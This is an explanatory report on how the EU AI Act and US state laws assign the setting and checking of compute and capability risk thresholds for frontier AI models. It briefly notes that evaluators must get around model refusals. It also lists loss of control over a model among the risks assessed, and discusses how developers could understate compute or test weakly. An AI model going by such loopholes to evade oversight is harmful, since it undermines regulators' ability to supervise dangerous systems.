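# Who decides when an AI model crosses a legal risk threshold in the EU, California, New York, Illinois and China

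## The decisions that a threshold law has to assign

Several governments now regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are large general-purpose systems. Their laws impose duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents, when a model or its developer crosses a threshold. A threshold can be a quantity, such as the amount of computation used to train the model or the developer's yearly revenue, or a description of something dangerous the model can do. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use thresholds. China's rules on generative AI rely more on filing, in which a provider submits a service or algorithm to the cyberspace authorities, who enter it on a public register.

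Someone has to set each threshold and decide whether a particular model has crossed it. Someone may also need the power to correct that decision if it is wrong. The laws divide these tasks differently among developers, regulators and outside reviewers.

### Scope thresholds and risk thresholds

A scope threshold determines whether a law's duties apply to a model or a company. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so presents systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and the fullest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according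 to *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in the online archive AGORA.

A risk threshold applies later, once a model's capabilities or risks have become serious enough to need stronger safeguards. A law can cover a model that is below every risk threshold.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that developers can measure easily and forecast early. It therefore proposes using compute as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look, and using what that look finds to decide whether to trigger additional safety measures.

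Some industries state risk thresholds as a likelihood of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and her co-authors reserve "risk threshold" for limits of this type, and call a line drawn at what a model can do a "capability threshold". They consider estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to base many decisions on alone, and recommend that companies rely mainly on capabilities for now. Most disputes over who decides concern capability thresholds.

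### Five decisions

A law that works through thresholds has to settle five matters, or leave them to settle themselves:

1. Who sets the scope threshold? A legislature can write the number into the statute or leave it to a regulator.
2. Who sets the risk threshold? The candidates are the legislature, a regulator and the developer itself.
3. Who makes the determination, meaning the judgement that a particular model has or has not crossed a threshold? One party may count the compute while another assesses the capabilities.
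4. Who can override the determination? An override is a legal power to replace the developer's determination with the authority's own, with binding effect. A power to demand documents, or to fine a developer for breaking its own rules, falls short of this, because the developer's determination stays in place.
5. Who may move the line afterwards?

A law can give each of these decisions to a different party. For example, a parliament could write a threshold of 10^26 operations into a statute and ask a standards agency to define the dangerous capabilities. Each developer would test its own models, a regulator could reverse the result, and a minister could raise the compute figure by order.

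Actual laws often give several of these decisions to the same body. In the EU, the legislature wrote the figure of 10^25 into the Act. The company that puts a model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. Under *Article 52*, in the text published by the Commission, the Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can amend the figure.

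In California, each large frontier developer defines its own risk thresholds and assesses its own models against them. The state's Department of Technology may recommend changes to the definitions that set the law's scope, but only the Legislature can make them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the bill would have let the Attorney General change those definitions directly.

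### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). These models are neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's software feeds the network text split into tokens (words or parts of words), compares the network's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly.

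Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive the usual estimate from the cost of a single token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

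training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If only part of a model's network is active for any one token, the formula counts only the active parameters. The formula is a good approximation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6 percent below the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a more detailed calculation.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

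6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

This is just under the EU threshold. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. If this later training uses another 2 × 10^24 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. Both the EU and California include later training in the count. California's threshold is still about nine times this total.

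A second method estimates the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand of them running at 40 percent of that speed would take about 26 days to perform the 9 × 10^24 operations in the example. An outsider who knows the size of a company's computing cluster and the length of a training run can make a rough check without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates and look for gaps between them.

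The count is still an estimate. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers, accepts a figure that is accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement. For a reported 9 × 10^24, that means a range of 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the model could be above or below the 10^25 threshold. But if the two parties disagree, they can compare chip logs and token counts to see where their figures diverge.

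Larger training runs produce better models on average, but Erben and colleagues find that compute does not reliably predict performance on any individual task. Some techniques applied late in training can also improve specific abilities considerably while using little compute. In one case they examine, a round of tuning on preferred and rejected answers took roughly 5 × 10^20 operations, about one eighty-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. The tuning raised an aggregate score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but the researchers warn that methods using so little compute may matter for systemic risk while adding very little to the compute total.

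The threshold also becomes outdated. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Society's growing ability to cope with a given capability and the limited number of models a regulator can examine are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues favoured raising the EU threshold to 10^26, a recommendation that does not represent the Commission's position.

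### Judging a capability

A risk threshold might read "gives meaningful help to a novice making a biological weapon". No formula can determine whether a model meets it, and competent people working in good faith could disagree.

Much depends on the choice of test, because a model might do very well on a written virology exam but make little difference in a laboratory trial. The exam measures what the model knows. The trial, in which some novices work with the model and others without it, comes closer to measuring how much the model would help someone do dangerous work, but it is slow and expensive, and for safety it has to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps.

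Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Models often refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who wants to know what the model could do for a determined user has to get around the refusals, supply suitable tools and allow many attempts. A tester who tries less hard will record a lower score, which can be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe. A test can show that a model has a capability, but failing to find the capability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

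Someone also has to interpret the results. Suppose 30 percent of novices with the model complete a difficult step, compared with 20 percent of those without it. Whether this is "meaningful" help depends on how important the step is and on what the comparison group could use. If each group has twenty people, the difference is only two people. California's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on a baseline. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so someone has to decide what counts as substantially similar.

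Who decides therefore matters far more for a capability threshold than for a compute threshold. Engineers should get similar compute figures from the same logs, but teams may honestly disagree about whether a given model has crossed a risk threshold.

### Safety frameworks

Developers usually set out their risk thresholds in a safety framework, a document that also describes how the company tests for them and what it will do when a model crosses one. California's statute calls this document a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

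Koessler and colleagues describe how a company could derive such thresholds. It would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model might lead to harm. From that map it would work out the capability at which the risk becomes too great, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That capability then serves as the working threshold. When they wrote in 2024, companies had skipped the first step. They had set capability thresholds without stating what likelihood or severity of harm they would accept, so it was unclear whether staying below the thresholds kept the risk acceptable.

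Companies wrote these documents before any law required them. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which maps particular capabilities to particular safety measures. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In 2025, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. It made the frameworks compulsory and left much of their content to the developers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

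### The case for and against letting developers decide

The main argument for letting the developer decide is that it knows the most about the model. It has the model, the training records and the staff who built both, and it can test the model before anyone outside has seen it. Even outside specialists know much less. Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission on this subject, had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. Regulators also have finite staff. The same study projected how many models would have passed 10^25 operations at dates up to August 2026, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 2,007 models. An authority that had to examine each one from scratch could quickly fall behind, which might delay launches.

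But the developer also has a commercial interest in the answer. A finding that a model has crossed a risk threshold can delay its release, restrict it or require expensive safeguards, and the people who make the finding work for the company affected. This can influence the result even if nobody lies, because a team can choose an easier test, stop looking sooner or interpret an ambiguous score generously. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits fixed in advance help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, although they concede that such limits may create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. A regulator does not have the developer's commercial interest, but it sees less of the evidence.

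These arguments apply to different decisions. A developer's superior information is a good reason to let it run the tests, but a poor reason to let it decide how much danger the public should accept, because that decision requires weighing harms against benefits and choosing how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but advise companies to start without waiting for them. The developer's conflict of interest is a reason for an override or an outside check. It is a stronger reason for capability judgements than for compute counts, because a false compute figure is easier to catch.

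Outside reviewers could in principle have access to the model and still be independent of its developer. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission acknowledged that the supply of external evaluators was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent. A developer and its reviewer could therefore disagree simply because they ran different tests, so a law that relies on outside review still needs a rule for whose result counts.

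## The EU AI Act and the classification of a model as a systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model first judges whether it presents systemic risk, mainly by counting training compute, and the European Commission can override that judgement. If the model is classified as presenting systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The threshold determines which models are covered by these duties, so the duties apply even if no test has found a dangerous capability.

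### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51, in the text published by the European Commission, a model with "high-impact capabilities" is classified as a systemic risk without any decision by the Commission. A model is also classified this way if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to measure them but names none. The Commission can add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that the Act empowers it to adopt. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of experts who worked on methods for categorising models, and it published six of their reports (JRC, 2025).

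Until a delegated act names benchmarks, classification depends almost entirely on the compute threshold. A model above the threshold is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk category. This presumption is rebuttable, which means that it stands unless the provider disproves it. The Commission has to make the case for including a model below the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, but they set out the interpretation of the Act that the Commission will use in enforcing it. Under that interpretation, the capability level of "the most advanced models" rises as the field advances. A model could therefore count as highly capable one year but not two years later, even if its capabilities have not changed. The 10^25 compute threshold stays fixed until it is amended, so the presumption gradually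 covers more models that are far from the frontier.

### What goes into the compute count

The basic formula leaves open which computation belongs in the total. In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It then works through the doubtful cases:

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
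| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider throws away | Yes |
| Earlier training of models whose parameters the provider merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
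| Research experiments that contribute only through what the staff learned | No |
| Training a parent model from which a smaller model learns (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |

Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a provider cannot lower its total by switching to coarser arithmetic.

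The rule on discarded data can decide the result. Take again the model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, whose basic training used 9 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the provider uses another model of the same size to write 10 trillion tokens of practice text, then keeps the best trillion and trains on them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token:

writing: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24

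training on the text it keeps: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23

total: 9 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 + 6 × 10^23 = 1.16 × 10^25

This model is over the threshold. If the count included only the text that the provider kept, writing it would add 2 × 10^23 operations and bring the total to 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

By contrast, the exclusion for distillation can keep a capable model well below the threshold even when its compute is counted correctly. A company can use 10^26 operations to train a large model and then train a much smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model may gain much of the larger one's ability, but its count excludes those 10^26 operations.

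The European Commission considers a model to begin with the large pre-training run and treats anything the provider does to it afterwards as further development of the same model. Updates after release add to the total training compute, so a model can cross the threshold while it is already on sale. A different company that modifies the model does not normally become a provider. According to the Commission's answers to common questions about the guidelines, it becomes one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

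### The two-week notice

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and that period can start as soon as "it becomes known" that the model will meet the condition, often before the model exists. Companies allocate chips and budgets well before a large pre-training run, so they can calculate roughly how much compute it will use. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the run starts.

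If a company finishes a plan on 1 March for a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training will not begin until May. If the plan is for 9 × 10^24 operations, the company does not have to notify yet, but it must track its actual and expected compute use throughout training and after release. If it then decides in July to add enough reinforcement learning to pass 10^25, the two weeks start when it can reasonably foresee passing that threshold.

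The notice must include the information showing that the model meets the condition. In practice, this is the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. The provider has to prove little at this step because it is reporting a fact against its own interest that nobody disputes.

Classifying a model is harder when the provider underestimates its compute or doesn't report it, because the Commission may have no other source for the figure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They point out that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use. A rough check based on the company's hardware would probably miss a small underestimate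 near the threshold.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the requirements for systemic risk, the Commission can designate the model itself once it learns of it. *Recital 113*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of part of the Act's preamble, extends this power to models not previously known to meet the requirements. To designate a model on this basis, the Commission would have to establish the facts that trigger classification. A provider that fails to notify also risks a fine, and it does not delay its duties, which start when the model meets the condition.

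### Arguing that a model is an exception

Under Article 52, in the version published by the European Commission, a provider must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" to keep a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations out of the systemic-risk class. The arguments must show that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, so if its evidence is inconclusive, the Commission must reject the arguments and the model stays in the class.

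The most natural argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act ties systemic risk to those capabilities, so a model without them has no systemic risk in the legal sense. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, either measured or forecast, for example by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. It also strongly advises providers to include anything else that bears on what the model can do:

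- its architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and how it trained the model
- the kinds of input and output it handles, the tools it is expected to use and how much text it can take in at once

The timing makes it difficult to argue for an exemption. The Act requires the provider to present its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training starts. The provider may then have to rely on forecasts about an untested model.

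The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations that scores well below the most advanced models is a plausible exception. If a model used fifteen times as much compute and its provider forecast the same scores, the Commission would have more reason to doubt the forecast.

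A provider could instead concede that its model is among the most capable and argue that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. The most obvious reason would be safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but under the guidelines neither existing nor planned safeguards exempt a model. On the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still has risks that someone must keep assessing, and the safeguards belong in the provider's compliance work. This is sensible if classification is meant to find models that need supervision, since a provider could otherwise escape supervision of its safeguards by announcing that it had them. But the position leaves little room for a highly capable model to qualify as an exception, and the guidelines give no example of one that would.

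The Commission must follow a fair procedure. Before it rejects a provider's argument, it sends the provider a draft decision, allows a response and gives access to the file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the argument.

The obligations apply in full while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and they end when it informs the provider that it has accepted them. After a rejection, the obligations date from when the model met the condition. A provider whose arguments were accepted must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if the information behind the decision turns out to have been substantially wrong or incomplete, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also still designate the model on other grounds.

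A provider must comply while the Commission considers its case, even if that case is strong. This protects the public during any delay but puts the burden on the provider. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for an answer. If the Commission takes many months, a provider that wins may benefit little, because it will already have done much of the work needed to comply.

### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

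A designation, which is a formal decision by the Commission, can reach a model below 10^25, where there is no presumption to help the Commission, which therefore has to justify the decision on the basis of seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens
- (c) the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
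- (d) the kinds of input and output, with the state of the art for each, including specialised types such as biological sequences
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- (f) a high impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
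- (g) the number of registered end-users

The European Commission must consider these criteria, but the annex does not weight them or set a minimum number that a model must meet. The Commission states in its FAQ on the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation.

A hypothetical model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens with the help of a much larger model. The formula gives 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. The model nevertheless matches the leading models at finding flaws in software, works for hours without supervision and has 40,000 business users in the EU. It would look ordinary under criteria (a) to (c), but its capabilities would strongly support designation under criterion (e), and its number of business users is well above the figure in criterion (f).

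It is less clear whether reach alone would be enough. Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent "impact" as well as for equivalent capabilities, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes models that pose systemic risks "because they have a significant impact on the internal market for other reasons" than being very capable. This suggests that the Commission could designate a mediocre model that is extremely popular. However, the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks. Its provider would therefore have a serious argument against designation, and only the EU courts could settle the question.

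Read literally, Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. The Commission interprets the duty more narrowly in its guidelines. Until a delegated act adds other triggers, a provider has to notify only if the model meets a compute threshold, either 10^25 or the separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's highly capable model. The provider of the 30-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission, which must find the model itself.

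A scientific panel of independent experts can help the Commission by sending its AI Office, which supervises these providers, a "qualified alert" about a model. Under Article 90, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification, but it must set out the facts and its reasons. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model or shift the burden to the provider. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission therefore had little prospect of an alert for most of the first year in which it could designate models.

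A designation on these criteria takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. Unlike a provider that failed to notify the Commission, this provider has no systemic-risk obligations for the period before that, because it could not have known the Commission would act.

This power covers only general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can do only one narrow task, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather, is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 operations. A specialised biology model could therefore be dangerous and still not qualify for designation, because the criteria in Annex XIII apply only to general-purpose models.

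### Reassessment and the courts

Six months after a model is designated under Annex XIII, its provider may ask the Commission to reassess the designation. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. New evaluation results or the arrival of much stronger models might qualify, but repeating the original objections would not. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

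Article 52 provides this procedure only for designations under Annex XIII. A provider has no equivalent right if its model passed the 10^25 threshold and the Commission rejected its arguments, although the same kind of evidence could support its case.

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a provider to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it, normally within two months of being notified. A designation and a rejection of the provider's arguments should both be open to challenge because each has binding legal effects. The provider has to show that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural requirement, misapplied the law or misused its powers. For example, if the Commission never sent the draft decision, the provider could argue that it had been denied its right to be heard. The losing side can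 appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

On complex technical questions, EU judges generally check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the Commission's conclusion, but they do not redo the assessment. A provider would probably lose if it only argued for a different reading of a benchmark, but it would have a better chance if it could show that the Commission had ignored an important result or compared its model with the wrong models.

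The judges give no such latitude on the meaning of the Act, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. A provider could argue, for example, that the Commission's guidelines set a stricter standard for rebuttal than the legislature chose. The guidelines require the provider's arguments to be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" appears in the equivalent provision of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, but not in Article 52.

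Challenging a Commission decision in court does not suspend it unless the court orders a suspension, so the provider usually has to comply in the meantime. If the provider wins, the court annuls the decision, but the Commission rather than the court then decides again how to classify the model. A provider that did not contest the presumption has no Commission decision to challenge.

### The missing list, and the contrast with ChatGPT

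Since 2 August 2025, the Commission has been able to accept or reject providers' arguments against classification and to designate models. Article 52 also requires it to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. By late November 2026, no list, designation or accepted rebuttal had become public.

The class may have members even without a published list. Every model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations enters it automatically unless the Commission accepts an argument against including it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish the list, but not its individual decisions. The Act also gives providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell which models providers have notified to the Commission, or whether a company that appears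 to have crossed that threshold disagrees that it has. Users and rival companies could check a provider's position against public information if they knew what it was.

The Commission has acted faster under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. According to the National Law Review, it announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It designated Reddit and Roblox at the same time, bringing the total number of designated services to 28.

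That designation covers ChatGPT as a service and does not establish whether the models behind it present systemic risk under the AI Act. The additional duties under the Digital Services Act begin only after the Commission has designated a service, which then has four months to comply, whereas the AI Act imposes duties from the start on the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission needs to act under the AI Act only if the provider objects or fails to notify.

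Counting users is easier than establishing a capability, but it still requires judgement. The Commission had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine, and concluded that it was because it can search the web in response to prompts. The retailer Zalando argued in court that visitors who had not seen information from outside sellers should not count. It could not distinguish them from visitors who had, and in September 2025 the General Court held that the Commission could count everyone. The judgment came more than two years after the designation. An AI provider facing a similar wait might have replaced its model before learning whether the Commission had been right to classify it.

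### Who can move the line

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, without a new law. Under Article 51, it "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It can also add benchmarks and indicators and, under Article 52, update the criteria in Annex XIII.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either body can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Blocking it takes a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Neither body can amend the act, so if the Commission proposed 10^26, they could not change it to 5 × 10^25. A government that wants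 a different number has to persuade the Commission to propose it.

France and Germany have been trying to raise the threshold for classifying a model as a systemic risk, to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025, and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

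The Commission has been slow to act since. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document that gave low priority to the criteria for designating models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the same document, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and cautions that low-priority measures may still be adopted in 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a new threshold.

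He expected "tens of models" to pass 10^25 in the following months. No reliable public count exists, and the earlier projection for the Joint Research Centre gave too wide a range to show how many models the AI Office would have to supervise.

The strongest reason to raise the threshold comes from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. If these are the capabilities of the most advanced models, a threshold that covers many models well behind the frontier conflicts with the definition. It also forces the providers of those models either to accept duties meant for providers of more advanced ones or to argue for an exemption. Reviewing routine rebuttals could take up much of the AI Office's limited time.

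However, a model does not become less dangerous just because a better one exists. If a certain level of hacking skill justified supervision in 2025, a model with the same skill could do similar damage in 2027 unless defences had improved. Steady improvement in algorithms is another reason not to raise the compute threshold, because it lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

A higher threshold would largely change who bears the burden of proof. At 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover a model such as Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission could still designate it, but would have to find evidence under Annex XIII and defend its decision using criteria it has so far put off specifying in more detail. If the Commission raised the threshold without developing those criteria, it would replace an automatic rule for models between 10^25 and 10^26 with an untried power to designate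 them.

Parliament and the Council left the figure unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, but under the consolidated text of 27 July, a model is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. No delegated act changing the figure had come to light by late November.

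## The EU AI Act and the judgement of how dangerous a classified model is

When a model is classified as a systemic risk, its provider still decides first whether it is too dangerous to release. The provider sets its own risk thresholds, tests the model against them and can release it without the European Commission's approval. The Commission can demand the evidence, test the model itself and, in a serious case, require the provider to withdraw it.

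### The duties in Article 55

*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, gives the provider of a classified model four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and document the tests
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use
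- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack

The article does not limit how much risk may remain after mitigation. A provider could test its model well, find that it helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and add filters, but it would still have to decide whether the filters were enough.

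The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a method for making that decision. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues led the expert working groups that drafted it.

A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to show compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request). A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Article 55 does not extend this presumption to the Code, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

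### How a signatory judges its own model

A signatory to the Code of Practice must write a safety framework before it releases the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the framework covers the events that trigger an evaluation, the categories of risk, the planned mitigations, the forecasting methods and the division of responsibility inside the company.

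Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might create.

For each of the four risks, the provider defines "systemic risk tiers", the Code's term for risk thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and must refer to the model's capabilities, but the provider may add other measures, such as the estimated likelihood of harm. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do now, so the provider always has to plan for a more dangerous model than the one it has. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) treats the tiers as a form of precommitment, which Koessler and colleagues also saw as an advantage of fixing limits in advance.

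After testing, the provider compares the model's results with the tiers. Suppose it has set a tier for cyber operations at 20 successful attacks out of 40 on simulated company networks, and the model succeeds in 17. Suppose also that users of the provider's previous model built better tools for it after release, which raised its score by four attacks. If the provider allows for a similar gain, the new model would reach 21, and the provider should treat the tier as crossed.

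A provider can still release a model that crosses a tier if it judges the risk acceptable with safeguards in place. The framework describes the safeguards that the provider would need at each tier. In the commitments that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories promise to make this "systemic risk acceptance determination" and use it to decide "whether or not to proceed" with development, release or use. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, then reassess the risk before proceeding.

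The signatory also sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. In it, the signatory explains in detail why it considers the risk acceptable and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can question the report, but the Code does not require the signatory to wait for the Office's response before releasing the model. The public may see only a summary of the report.

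### What limits the provider's choices

Under the Code, each provider decides where to set its tiers. One company could set its cyber tier at 20 attacks out of 40 and another at 30, or they could use different attacks. The Code limits this freedom mainly by specifying what the provider's reasoning must take into account.

In general, the provider's methods must be "at least the state of the art". A provider that relied on an old multiple-choice exam while its competitors ran realistic trials would struggle to meet that standard. The standard also becomes stricter as testing improves, without anyone having to amend the Code.

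The provider must also apply its acceptance criteria with a "safety margin" that allows for three kinds of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, and users may find ways around the safeguards. The four extra attacks in the cyber example are a margin for the first kind. The Code gives no figure and requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk, so a provider under commercial pressure could choose a small one. However, the provider would have to describe the margin in its report to the AI Office, which could then see if it was implausibly small.

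The provider must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must state its assumptions and uncertainties. If a company forecasts that one of its models will cross a biological tier in nine months, the AI Office can ask in advance whether the corresponding safeguards will be ready. A badly wrong forecast is also evidence about the quality of the company's other estimates.

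The Code also regulates who inside the company handles the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis released in October, distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that it is managed effectively. Dividing these responsibilities makes it harder for the team that wants to release a model to approve its own assessment, but the people who hold them may all work for the provider.

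### External evaluators and the exceptions

A signatory must have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies to a given risk.

A provider does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the full assessment. This means the provider doesn't have to pay for the same tests again after a minor update. But the provider decides whether its model qualifies, and a model can score about the same as its predecessor on ordinary benchmarks while being better at one dangerous task.

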